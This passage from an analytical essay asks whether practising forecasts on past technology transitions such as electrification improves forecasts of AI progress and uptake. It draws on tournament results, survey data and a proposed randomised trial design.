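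Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The questions on climate technology show why the AI results are weak evidence about expertise. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more hopeful about technology in general. The four AI questions can't settle this, because the rapid improvement of language models affected the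 outcomes of all four. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, they provide about as much evidence as two independent questions.

The tournament also tested general forecasting skill rather than practice on past transitions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the superforecasters as people with a track record over short horizons. The organisers didn't train anyone on electrification or computing, or compare people before and after such training. The results show that a good record on other subjects gave no advantage on AI. Practice on the history of computing might have led the superforecasters to expect faster improvement, while practice on factory motors might have made them even more sceptical.

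One earlier experiment suggests that feedback on AI questions can help. Sarma and colleagues describe how the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters kept predicting scores that were too low. At least for forecasts a year or two ahead, an hour of practice on old technologies should therefore be judged against an hour of practice on last year's AI questions. Knowledge of the field may have helped the researchers learn from their mistakes. But in Wise's study of American predictions from 1890 to 1940, expertise in the field made no difference, so knowing the technology may not always help.

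### Reading curves and judging uptake

Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. It was 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the best score was 40.7%, and 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 80.9%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. Some of the forecasters who explained their Cybench answers had argued only that the test looked hard and had not extended the existing trend. Practice on the growth curves of past technologies could plausibly correct that mistake.

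The forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They underestimated this growth even though they were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030. However, they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the actual figure was 0.6%.

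So no simple correction such as "expect more" would have worked throughout. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found the same in an older set of 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If AI questions are harder than most, people who calibrate themselves on other subjects will tend to be overconfident about AI, like the forecaster in the example whose success rate fell from 70% to 55%.

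### When a true lesson makes forecasts worse

The lesson that adoption takes decades is the most likely source of negative transfer. Suppose a forecaster would have given a 40% chance that AI will clearly raise productivity growth within ten years. After the electrification exercise she says 20%. If the true chance is *p*, her expected Brier score changes by

(0.2 − *p*)² − (0.4 − *p*)² = 0.4*p* − 0.12

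Lower scores are better, so the lesson helps her if *p* is below 30%, the midpoint between her two answers, and hurts her if *p* is above it. Her expected score improves by 0.08 if the true chance is 10% and worsens by 0.08 if it is 50%, though what she learned about factories is equally true in both cases.

The revenue figures suggest that the lesson would have made her forecasts of AI uptake in 2025 worse. A defender of practicing on past transitions can fairly answer that she would have been misapplying it, since electric motors went from 5% to 25% of factory power in ten years, while the productivity gains took four decades. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI and is weak evidence of whether their output has risen. A trainee who remembered the details would therefore expect sales to grow quickly and productivity to rise slowly, which is consistent with the revenue figures so far.

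People may forget the details of the transitions they study and remember only a general rule. The Canadian analysts learned from a careful course to be less sure about everything, and the researchers in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up overreacted to a correct finding about overconfidence and became underconfident. Trainees are likely to remember a rule like "It always takes longer than you think" after they have forgotten which technologies it described. Training on several transitions with very different lags should make them less likely to form such a rule. It would also help to ask them what would have to be true of a new technology for the long delay to recur.

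### Long horizons, and technology that improves itself

A strong argument for historical practice is that people can't learn about long horizons from current questions. Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted. Somebody who practises only on questions lasting two or three years will keep seeing trends hold, and may learn to trust them too much. In the factory exercise, the productivity trend held for twenty years and then failed badly, which a trainee can experience only through a question with a long horizon. *Quantified Intuitions* also covers long spans in its calibration deck on how the world has changed over 200 years, but it uses factual questions.

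The tournament's results are also a reason not to rely on short-run accuracy as a substitute. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so picking the best short-run forecasters would not settle the disagreement. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range, because nobody can yet say which of those views are right. Practice with long horizons could in principle do more, but nobody has shown that people get better at twenty-year forecasts by making them.

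Critics can reply that AI may speed up its own development, so that even a forecaster who had mastered every earlier transition would be too slow. Some experts expect an explosion of capabilities to result. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions about this mechanism that the Forecasting Research Institute wrote for its panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts are far more cautious than AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, so most of these experts seem to doubt that such an explosion is close. This is weak reassurance, because the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress on its AI questions.

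Self-improvement is partly a matter of degree. Factories with electric motors made electric motors, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. A trainee can learn from such cases that this feedback exists and that it did not lead to runaway growth. She can't learn how strong the effect becomes when the technology does most of the research, which is what matters. The critics seem to me right about growth curves and lags, where old cases could mislead badly. They seem less persuasive about calibration and base rates, because a forecaster who thinks self-improvement might upset every trend still has to put a probability on it.

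### What an experiment would need

A randomised trial like the one suggested for pastcasting could test directly whether the skill carries over to AI. One group would practise on past transitions, another on recently resolved AI questions, and a third on neither. All three would then forecast new AI questions that resolve within two years.

The experiment would have to be large. The difference between trained and untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

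15.7 / *d*²

people. That is about 175 people per group if *d* is 0.3. If only half of the benefit survives the move to AI, *d* falls to 0.15 and each group needs about 700. The petroleum study, with fewer than thirty in each group, could not have come close.

Even a large trial of this kind would not test long-horizon forecasting, which is the main reason to use old technologies. Researchers could measure that skill by training people on some past transitions and testing them on others, for example with twenty-year questions about computing after practice on factory power. Success would not prove that the skill extends to AI, but if practice on one old technology did not improve forecasts about another, there would be little reason to expect it to help with AI, which differs from both.
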